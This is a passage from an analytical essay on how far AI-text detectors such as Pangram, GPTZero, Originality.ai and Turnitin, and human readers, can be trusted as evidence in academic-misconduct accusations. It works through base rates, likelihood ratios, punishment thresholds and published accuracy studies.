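The last term is the likelihood ratio, here 90%/1% = 90. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before the flag and 90 to 19 after it, which is 83% again. This form separates the detector's contribution from what the accuser believed beforehand. A detector company can measure the likelihood ratio, but it cannot know the base rate in a particular course.

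A likelihood ratio of 90 is also an average over all flagged texts. A score just above the threshold is usually weaker evidence than that, and a very high score is stronger.

### How sure to be before punishing someone

Suppose a panel believes with probability p that a student is guilty. If it punishes the student, it risks a false finding of guilt, with cost C_fp. If it dismisses the case, it risks missing a real one, with cost C_fn. The expected cost of punishing is (1 − p) × C_fp, and the expected cost of dismissing is p × C_fn. Punishing is the better choice only when the first is smaller, which means

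p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard. A school that uses this standard in effect treats punishing an innocent student as no worse than letting a guilty one off.

Many people would consider a false finding worse than missing a real case. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false finding is ten times as bad as missing a real case, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, so the odds after the flag must be at least 10 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 90, the odds before the flag must be at least 1 to 9. This detector therefore reaches the threshold only where at least 10% of texts are machine-generated.

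Treating a false finding as ten times as bad as a missed case is a value judgement. A student wrongly found to have cheated can lose a degree or a visa. A missed case gives someone an undeserved mark, is unfair to classmates who did the work and may encourage others to cheat. Someone who thinks a false finding is only three times as bad would set the threshold at 75%, and a base rate of just over 3% would be enough to meet it.

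The 91% also has to cover the whole accusation, including the claim that the student broke a course rule.

WSU's hearing boards effectively applied a stricter rule, since they would not find against a student on a detector result alone, whatever the base rate. A third of cases failed for this reason. Some of those students probably had submitted machine-generated work, but the university accepted missing them to protect those who had not.

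The threshold is much lower for milder responses. If an unnecessary conversation with a student does a tenth as much harm as a missed case, an instructor should have the conversation whenever the probability is above 9%. The detector in the example reaches that probability at a base rate of about 0.1%. This supports the practice of the WSU instructors who used scores only to decide which essays to check. But the argument holds only if the conversation does little harm, and Davis reports "growing distress and anger" among students over accusations based on false positives.

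Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose a different way to handle the trade-off, in which an institution first caps the error rate it will tolerate, such as a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and then compares how well detectors perform within that cap. A cap is easy to announce and check, and it limits the average risk to honest writers, but it does not guarantee that flags are reliable. If only 1% of texts are machine-generated, a detector with a 0.5% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity will be wrong in about 35% of the cases it flags.

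### Forty essays by one student

A student who hands in five essays a term for eight terms has submitted 40. If each essay has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Even if a detector correctly classifies 99% of human-written essays, a school that scans every essay should expect it to falsely flag a third of honest students at least once before they graduate. About 6% would get two or more false flags.

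In practice, errors across one student's 40 essays are not independent, because someone whose prose is plain and regular in one essay will probably write that way in the next. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, therefore treats the false-positive rate as varying from student to student and the published rate as only an average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of students write in a way that gives each of their essays a 15% chance of a false flag, while for everyone else the chance is about 0.26%. The average is still 1%, so the school gets the same total number of false flags. The share of honest students with at least one false flag falls from 33% to about 14%, but students in the small group would average six each.

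Three false flags are not unusual for a student in the small group whose writing is often falsely flagged, so a panel can't rule out error just because a student has been flagged repeatedly. The panel could learn more by running the detector on something the same student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags that too, its flags on the student's other work are very weak evidence.

### A second detector

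An instructor with one flag may look for corroboration from another detector. If the two detectors made independent errors and each had a likelihood ratio of 90, their combined ratio would be 8,100. At a base rate of 5%, the second flag would then raise the probability that the text was machine-generated from 83% to 99.8%.

Detectors often make the same mistakes because many of them respond to similar features, such as predictable wording. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays, all written by people. The average false-positive rate was 61%. If the detectors' errors had been independent, they would have unanimously flagged about three essays, but they unanimously flagged 18.

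How much the second detector's flag adds depends on how the detector behaves on texts that the first has already flagged. Suppose that, among these texts, it flags 95% of the machine-generated ones and 50% of the human-written ones. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of 95/50, or 1.9, and raises the probability that a text is machine-generated only from 83% to 90%, which is still below the 91% threshold.

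If three detectors have the same false-positive rate, an instructor who tries all three and reports only one that flags the text has up to three times that rate of false positives. Anyone who uses more than one detector should report every result, including those that did not flag the text.

Evidence from outside the text is much more useful, because it tends to fail for different reasons. Suppose the version history shows that the student pasted in the whole essay at once, and that this is ten times as common with machine-generated essays as with human-written ones. The figure of ten is invented, and students who draft in another program also paste whole essays. Added to one flag, the paste would raise the probability that the essay was machine-generated from 83% to about 98%.

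### The limit on any detector

Better software can help only up to the limit that Schnell gives for an ideal detector: an average error of ½ × (1 − TV) when half of all texts come from each source. The ideal detector always picks the likelier source, so all its errors come from the overlap between human and machine writing:

1 − TV = Σ min[P_H(x), P_A(x)]

P_H(x) is the probability that a human author would produce the text x, and P_A(x) is the probability that a machine would. If a person could have written a text, however unlikely, no detector can show with certainty from the text alone that a machine wrote it.

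The formula does not say how large TV is. It also limits the two kinds of error taken together, and a developer can trade one for the other. For any detector,

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine-generated text is 0.9, the limit allows a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to catch up to 90.1% of machine-generated texts. Whether anyone could build such a detector depends on how the two distributions overlap.

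The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 90% of the machine-generated texts in a collection and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, then TV for that collection must be at least 0.89. Good test results therefore show that human and machine texts of that kind can be distinguished. The limit also applies only to a fixed observation. A longer text may contain more evidence, a watermark makes machine output more distinctive, and drafts or an oral exam add information that the finished essay lacks.

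Garland uses the same inequality to argue that the variety among students creates a problem that no engineering can solve. Suppose 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of machine output. A detector that catches 80% of machine-generated texts must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest work. That comes to at least 7.5% of all honest work, or at least 750 false flags if 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay. If a university instead promises every student a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and even one student writes within 0.05 of the model, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-generated work.

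The mathematics is sound, but the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrations, as Garland says, and the real values are hard to establish. Separating a group's writing from machine output with a classifier proves that the two are far apart, but failing to separate them doesn't prove that they are close, because the classifier may just be bad.

There is evidence against such a large overlap in at least one setting. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The detector flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, although about half of the applicants in the data came from institutions outside the United States. If a tenth of them had written almost exactly like a chatbot, a detector that catches most machine text would have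 flagged many of their essays. Garland's assumptions are more plausible for tasks that leave little room for variety, such as a 500-word summary of a set article.

### What surveys can say about the base rate

In surveys, nearly all students say they use AI, but far fewer say they submit text it wrote. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. Of the students polled, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, most often to have it explain concepts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it in their work, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

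American surveys suggest a similar or somewhat higher rate. Slashdot's *85% of College Students Report AI Use* summarises an Inside Higher Ed survey in which 19% of students said they had generated full essays. In January 2026 the education company Packback surveyed students who had used its platform, and 80% said they never had AI write an entire assignment.

These are shares of students, but the formula uses the share of texts that are machine-generated. If 20% of students each submit machine-generated work for one assignment in ten, the base rate is 2% and a flag from the example detector is right 65% of the time. If they do it for every assignment, the base rate is 20% and the flag is right 96% of the time, but the survey answer is the same. Students may also hide what they do, even in a survey.

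Survey questions about how often students use AI are even less help. More than half of American students use it for coursework at least weekly, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*, but asking a chatbot to explain photosynthesis counts as use. In a survey by the College Board (2026), 74% of faculty reported that students were using AI to write essays. That figure is a share of teachers, and a teacher who had seen one such essay in a class of 100 could truthfully be counted in it.

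AI use also varies by campus and subject. At Brown University, 56% of undergraduates who responded to a survey used generative AI daily or weekly, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026). At St. Olaf, a small college in Minnesota, 13% used it often or very often, and 28% never did. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that the share of non-users ranged from 21% in the natural sciences and mathematics to 49% in interdisciplinary studies. Within one course, the base rate could be close to zero for an essay written in an exam room and high for an online discussion post that counts for 2% of the grade.

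An instructor can try to estimate the base rate from the detector's own results. If f is the share of texts that it flags, then

π = (f − α) / (s − α)

In a large collection, the share of texts flagged can be used to estimate how many are machine-generated. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that Turnitin's software rated 3.5% of its first 38 million submissions as at least 80% AI-written. If a score that high had a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, about 2.8% of the submissions were machine-generated and 28% of the flags were wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same sensitivity, only about 3% of the flags were wrong. Even with 38 million texts, these estimates depend heavily on an error rate that someone has to measure separately.

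In a single class, chance makes the estimate nearly useless. If the detector flags four essays out of 30, the formula gives a base rate of 14%. But the 95% confidence range for four out of 30 allows base rates from about 3% to 33%, so the PPV could be anywhere from 74% to 98%.

When an instructor scans only the essays that sound wrong, the base rate of machine-generated text is higher among those essays than in the rest of the class. The instructor can legitimately start from that higher rate, but cannot then cite how an essay sounded as further evidence that the flag is correct, because that would count the same evidence twice.

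Isley and colleagues found that 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones submitted flagged essays in the latest cycle. A panel that used these figures as separate base rates for the two groups could punish one student and clear another on identical evidence because one was international and the other domestic. It would be fairer to report the PPV at several plausible base rates and to penalise a student only if the case is still strong enough at the lowest.

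### If most students use AI, are most flags correct?

Flags are often correct, even though Davis's 1,485 false ones sound damning. If a fifth of WSU's assignments were machine-generated, the example detector would have correctly flagged about 26,700 of them and wrongly flagged about 1,190 human-written ones. An instructor who picked a flag at random would have been right 96% of the time.

The admissions essays are the best evidence for this reply. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, although each had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. GPTZero provided free access to its software for the study, but Isley and colleagues got similar results with another detector, Pangram. GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT. Even at a rate of 1%, false flags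 would explain at most about one in 50 of the applicants flagged in 2025. The programme banned AI altogether, so applicants could not defend themselves by saying it had only helped with the wording.

The reply is weaker for an ordinary course. The 94% in the British survey includes many uses that instructors allow or require, so it cannot be used as the base rate of forbidden text. The admissions programme also had a record of almost no false flags on the same kind of essay from the same kind of applicant, and few instructors have a comparable record for their own assignments.

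Even if 96% of flags were correct, the other 4% at WSU would be about 1,190 pieces of honest work in a single term. A school that penalised every flag would punish the students who wrote that work, and the accuracy of the other flags would not help them. A 96% chance that a flag is correct is more than enough to justify a conversation or a look at the drafts.

High AI use can also go along with better evasion. Davis mentions tools that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. If enough students use them, sensitivity might fall from 90% to 30% while the false-positive rate stays at 1%. The detector would then flag fewer students who used AI but just as many honest ones. At a base rate of 20%, the share of correct flags would fall from 96% to 88%, below the 91% threshold.

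## Two tests of detector accuracy, in 2023 and 2025

The detector in those examples, with its false-positive rate of 1% and sensitivity of 90%, was hypothetical. The rates researchers have measured for real detectors vary widely. In the 2023 experiment with 91 English-test essays, a group at Stanford University found an average false-positive rate of 61%. In 2025, two researchers at the University of Chicago found that one commercial detector almost never flagged human writing.

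Both results are sound for what was tested, but the tests covered different detectors and different kinds of writing. Which result is the better guide to an accusation depends on the detector used and the kind of text.

### Seven detectors and 91 English-test essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a small test of seven detectors on human-written essays. Of these essays, 91 came from a Chinese educational forum and were written for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The other 88 were by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated, compared with about 5% of the American essays. Only two of the TOEFL essays got past all seven detectors.

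The researchers blamed perplexity, which tends to be low when someone has a small vocabulary and chooses common words. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this explanation, the team asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. (This and the 61.3% are the published figures, as Schnell quotes them; an earlier version of the paper differs slightly.) When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had edited both sets, but only the simplified essays were flagged more often, so the detectors were evidently responding to the vocabulary regardless of who had chosen it.

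Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and all the TOEFL essays came from one website. The two groups of writers differed in more than their first language. One group was taking an English exam and the other consisted of schoolchildren, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to writing in a second language. The essays were also short, which gave the detectors less text to analyze.

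Detectors of that period also missed a lot of machine text. *AI for scientific integrity*, a review of such tools, describes a 2023 study that used questions from 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers, and a detector from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, missed 49%. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Are second-language writers still at a disadvantage?

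An early contrary result came from ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. Jiang, a research scientist there, and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished people's GRE essays from ChatGPT's with close to 100% accuracy. According to Schnell, they found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged second-language writers, even though perplexity was one of the features the detectors used.

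Schnell thinks the two results are compatible. Liang's group tested general-purpose detectors on essays from an unfamiliar source, while Jiang's group built detectors for one exam and tested them on that exam. A school that buys a detector is usually in the same situation as Liang's group.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by learners of the language and 450 by Czech schoolchildren. They measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. The learners' essays were less predictable, with an average entropy of 3.48 against 3.19 for the children's. On Liang's English essays, the same method gave 2.50 for the TOEFL group and 2.99 for the Americans, consistent with the 2023 result.

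Their explanation is that language learners' small vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, while their grammatical mistakes make it less so. Czech has a complex system of word endings, so learners have more opportunities to make mistakes.

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against learners. The simplest, which uses word frequencies, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the children's, a difference that could be due to chance. The kind of writing affected this detector's errors far more than the writer's first language did. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts of the kind it had trained on, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021.

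The best evidence for English comes from Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays, which found no sign that GPTZero's false-positive rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test. But applicants to a competitive master's programme write better English than many first-year students, and they had time to revise.

A detector that treats everyone's unaided writing alike can still flag second-language writers more often, because they may have more reason to ask a chatbot to correct their English. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe a test on letters to a dermatology journal by authors from three Asian countries and the United States. After ChatGPT had polished the letters to make them more readable, detectors flagged 75–85% of them, whatever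 the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors had classified 97–100% of the originals as human. They also object that working at an American institution doesn't make someone a native speaker. That objection weakens the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't affect the rise in flagged letters after polishing.

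Results for English may not hold in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 8% for Originality.ai on Arabic articles. The detector flagged 88% of the articles after either of two language models had lightly polished them.

None of these studies gives separate error rates for neurodivergent writers, such as autistic or dyslexic people. The results for second-language writers are no substitute, since dyslexia, for example, may affect spelling and sentence structure differently than writing in a second language does.

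### The Chicago test

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, started with 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. The researchers then had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and about the same length.

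They ran all of this through Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and through RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2's output. RoBERTa was useless because it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the type of text. The next table shows how the commercial detectors did. The first figure in each cell is the false-positive rate, and the second is the share of machine text the detector missed from whichever of the four models it handled worst.

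| Type of text | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
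| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each detector and each type of text, picking the one that gave the best results on these same passages. Someone checking a single essay can't tune a detector this way. Pangram's threshold, for example, was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels.

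The researchers also tried fixed thresholds. At 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine text, depending on which model wrote it. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed up to 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the text written by Claude Opus 4.

Pangram made no false flags in 1,992 passages, but by the rule for studies that record no errors, its actual rate of false flags on such texts could be as high as about 1 in 660. Even at that rate, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 650, compared with 90 for the invented detector. If that ratio held for student essays and 5% of them were machine-generated, about 97% of flags would be correct.

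### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Detectors use different scales, so a score of 0.9 from one is not comparable with 0.9 from another. Jabarian and Imas propose a cap on false positives, which allows detectors to be compared despite this difference. They set each detector's threshold so that its false-positive rate on the human passages was roughly within the cap, then checked how much machine text it caught.

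With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero, which did well in the table, missed everything because its scores bunch at the two ends of the scale. About 0.7% of the human passages scored so close to the maximum that a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would also miss all the machine text. When the researchers raised the cap to 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 3%.

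A cap on false flags is reliable only for texts like those used to set it. Half of the Chicago passages come from novels, so a detector could meet the cap on average while exceeding it on short reviews. None of the passages is a student essay. The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap the researchers tried, 0.01%, because a single false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%.

### Old essays as a control

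To measure false positives, a researcher has to be certain that people wrote the texts. That is hard with recent texts, because their writers may not admit to using a chatbot. Almost nobody could have used one for an essay before ChatGPT came out, so a detector that flags an essay from 2020 is almost certainly wrong.

The admissions study by Isley and colleagues is the most useful test of this kind. It covers about 37,000 essays of 250 to 500 words, roughly half of them from before ChatGPT. The table gives the range of false-positive rates over the three early admissions cycles. Each applicant submitted five essays, and the last column shows how many applicants had at least one essay falsely flagged.

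| What counts as a flag | Per essay | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

A "mixed" verdict is much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict. If the programme had treated both Pangram verdicts as proof, it would have accused about one in eight honest applicants in 2022.

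The two columns also help show whether false flags fall repeatedly on the same few people, a question from the forty-essay example. Pangram's error rate in 2022 was 2.8% per essay. At that rate, independent errors would have affected 13.2% of applicants, while errors that all fell on the same people would have affected only 2.8%. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors in this group clustered only slightly.

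These essays have another advantage over the Chicago passages, which came from public data sets that a detector company might have used for training. Admissions essays are private, so a detector that does well on them was probably not trained on them.

The researchers also removed page headers, essay questions and formatting marks before running the detectors. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An instructor who pastes in an essay with the assignment question could get a different result from one who pastes in the essay alone.

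Testing a detector on old essays doesn't measure how much machine text it misses. It may also understate today's false-positive rate if people have started to write more like the chatbots they read. The 2022 deadline fell a day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags might be correct, although the researchers consider this unlikely.

### From an average to one essay

Suppose an instructor has a flag from one of the better detectors. How far the low error rates apply depends on the text.

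Short passages are riskier. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of under 50 words, such as a brief review or a forum post. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 44% of the short news passages written by any one model, and Pangram up to 22%, but judging by these percentages, there were probably only nine such passages per model. Originality.ai rejected some of the short passages as too short to score.

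Detectors also flag some subjects more than others. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram on unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and found that it flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. GPTZero flagged 1% and 15%. Some of those authors had probably used AI, so nobody can say how many of the flags were wrong. But the detectors' rates also differed by subject when the researchers had the same model rewrite every abstract, with Pangram flagging 74% of the chemistry abstracts and 92% of the theology ones. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from how the detectors respond to each field's prose.

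Those flags on rewritten abstracts also show that low error rates on untouched writing don't carry over to edited text. Every passage in the Chicago test was written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, so the test's error rates don't cover a draft that a student wrote and then asked a chatbot to improve.

Much real writing probably falls in between, and there the leading detectors disagree more often. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Emi and Spero of Pangram, compared GPTZero's labels with Pangram's on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human, but only 10 of the second 500 AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the 108 could be Pangram's false positives, GPTZero's misses or texts that an editor had partly rewritten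 with AI.

Detectors work better on text from new language models than one might expect. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words from before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, plus text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including nearly 10% of the fiction. When the models had simple instructions, each detector missed at most two of 297 machine-written passages.

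With zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or higher if errors cluster by author, since each author supplied five passages. The authors were also established writers, whose prose may resemble a chatbot's less than a student's does. Pangram and GPTZero both gave "mixed" verdicts to some of the old admissions essays but to none of Epoch AI's human passages, which supports this possibility.

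More elaborate instructions made the machine text harder to spot, and the detectors missed 10–18% of it and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Results vary even more for text disguised with software. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all of this text while GPTZero missed much of it, but in the later test by Karr and colleagues, which used different disguising software, both missed nearly all of it. So a clean result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The students a detector catches may mostly be those who didn't try to hide what they did, along with some who only wanted their grammar fixed.

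### One passage with two verdicts

In July 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI for a post he had published about a year earlier. The accuser had run one section through Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-generated with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says he publishes nothing written or edited by a language model. He repeated the test and got the same result. Then he entered the whole essay, and Pangram labelled it 100% human-written, also with high confidence.

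The section is about 300 words long and the essay about 5,000. Pangram's percentage is a share of the text, so if the section's result was right, the essay's should have been about 6% AI. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, he found that Pangram rated some of them 100% human.

At least one of the two high-confidence labels must be wrong, whoever wrote the section, so the example is useful even to a reader who doubts deBoer's account.

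The way Pangram handles long texts probably explains the contradiction. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which used an earlier version, the software scores a short text in a single pass. For a long text, it uses a sliding window to score segments, then combines the results. The software judged only the section when it was submitted alone, but within the essay the section may have shared segments with neighbouring paragraphs, whose style could have lowered the score.

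deBoer reports that he could also change the label on a passage by changing the text around it. Context can make a detector more accurate, because a paragraph in the middle of a human essay is usually human as well. But the same tendency would protect a student who pasted one chatbot paragraph into an essay of their own, and it could hurt a student whose honest paragraph sits in a group report next to machine-written ones.

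The accuser had also chosen which section to test. A 5,000-word essay contains 16 separate passages of 300 words. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one such passage in 1,000, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag somewhere in the essay is then

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

For a writer with 100 essays of that length online, the chance that the detector falsely flags at least one rises to about 80%. Someone who searches a prolific author's work for a passage that a detector flags will therefore probably find one, even if the author has never used a chatbot. The accuser should at least report how many passages they tried and the detector's result for the whole text.

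None of this gives an error rate for Pangram, because deBoer was trying to make the software fail. He says he found it fairly easy to write passages that it wrongly flagged, but he doesn't report how often it gets ordinary passages wrong. He complains mostly about people who use the tool as a "one-shot gotcha machine".

### The companies' own figures

Pangram's published false-positive rate has fallen from 0.19% in 2024 to 0.02% now, according to the blog post *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations* (2026). Another post, *Pangram is good*, gives the company's claimed rate as 1 in 10,000, although its author found one false positive in 800 texts. At the claimed rate, a sample that size would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one false positive, so this result alone doesn't refute the claim.

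The admissions essays are a better check. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants in the early years. Each applicant wrote five essays, so it wrongly flagged at least 0.06% of essays, or about 1 in 1,700. That rate is still very low, but it is three to six times the company's current figures. Among 100,000 honest essays, it would produce about 60 false flags, compared with 10 or 20 at the company's rates.

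Companies also publish figures about their rivals. In Pangram's 2024 report, Emi and Spero reported a false-positive rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai and said that GPTZero missed 10% of machine text. Independent testers have since found lower rates for both, at least on English texts. The products may have improved, or the Pangram team may have used harder texts.

Turnitin says its software wrongly flags at most 4% of sentences. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have an 87% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged sentence. An accuser therefore shouldn't treat one highlighted sentence as evidence that a machine wrote it.

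| Detector | A company's figure for false positives | Independent results on English text |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.01–0.02% (its own) | None in 1,992 passages (Jabarian and Imas); at least 0.06% of old admissions essays (Isley and colleagues); none in 495 passages (Epoch AI) |
| GPTZero | 2.0% (Pangram's, 2024) | 0.7%; 0.1–0.3% for "AI" with high confidence; none in 495 |
| Originality.ai | 9.2% (Pangram's, 2024) | 0.1%; not tested on the admissions essays; 4% |
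| Turnitin | Below 1% (its own) | Not included in any of the three |

Some smaller tests also found no errors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public collection and 200 new machine-written ones, and both detectors classified all of them correctly. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments with no false positives. These results are compatible with true false-positive rates of up to 1.5% for the 200 human texts and 1.9% for the 160 assignments.

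### Which detectors meet the forensic requirements?

Foundational validity requires realistic tests with known error rates. Pangram and GPTZero come close to it, but only for the claim that a language model produced most of an English text of at least a few hundred words. Several groups outside the two companies have tested both detectors on thousands of texts and found false-positive rates below 1% for a clear "AI" verdict. There is no large test on ordinary coursework, including lab reports and the work of weaker writers, though a university with old student essays could run one.

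Neither detector has reached that point for other claims. A "mixed" verdict has a false-positive rate several times higher, and these studies don't establish how often it is right about texts that really are mixed. An "AI" verdict doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote a paper or only rephrased it. Passages under 50 words are too short to support an accusation, and deBoer's experience suggests caution with passages cut from longer texts too.

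Originality.ai is harder to rely on. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% in one test at a fixed threshold and nearly 10% on fiction in another, so an accuser would need results for the kind of writing in dispute. RoBERTa fails however the evidence is interpreted, and a free detector on an unfamiliar website could well be built on a similar model.

An instructor who relies on a Pangram or GPTZero flag has to show validity as applied in each case. The instructor should be able to state the software version, the exact label and the length of the text, and should have entered the whole essay without the assignment question. If the student wrote a theology paper in a second language and used a grammar tool that the course allowed, the low error rates measured on novels and news articles are weak evidence that the flag is correct.

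Turnitin may be accurate enough, but a school that relies on it can't use the results for Pangram or GPTZero to show this. The school would have to cite independent tests of Turnitin's own software, rather than the company's claim that its false positive rate is below 1%.

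## How well human readers recognise machine text

Many accusations begin when a teacher, editor or moderator reads a text and decides, without using any software, that it sounds like a chatbot. That person is acting as a forensic examiner, and a black-box study can measure their errors too. Some readers are nearly perfect and others do no better than chance, but both groups tend to be confident.

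### Five readers and 300 articles

The best results for human readers come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paired 150 nonfiction articles from American publications, such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, with articles that language models wrote under the same titles. Freelancers read the 300 articles in five batches of 60 and gave each one a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of reasons. They never learned which of their verdicts were wrong.

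Five people read the first batch of articles. Four of them didn't use chatbots for writing, and they flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience to the fifth. On the same batch, the five experienced readers caught 93% of the machine articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

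Only these five went on to the other batches, which included paraphrased text, articles by OpenAI's o1-pro (a model none of them had seen before), and o1-pro articles written with instructions to avoid the clues the readers had listed. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300, a machine text they took for human. Of the detectors the researchers tested on the same articles, only Pangram did about as well.

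The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false-positive rate on such articles could still be as high as 2%. That is a good result, but it comes from one research group's test of five readers on professionally edited journalism, so it doesn't show how well the same people would do on first-year lab reports.

Individual panel members were much less reliable. Their false-positive rates ranged from 1% to 12% across all five batches, and one member wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in a single batch. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author and so detected only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones.

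Individually, these experts caught an average of 87% of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. If 5% of texts were machine-generated, a single expert's flag would be correct about 45% of the time.

### Teachers and admissions officers

Most teachers are poor at recognising machine text. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested 89 trainee teachers in Germany and 200 experienced teachers, mostly in Britain and North America, on four short English essays each. School students wrote two of the essays, and an early version of ChatGPT wrote the other two. The trainees did no better than chance. The experienced teachers recognised 73% of the student essays but only 38% of ChatGPT's, mainly because they took most essays for student work.

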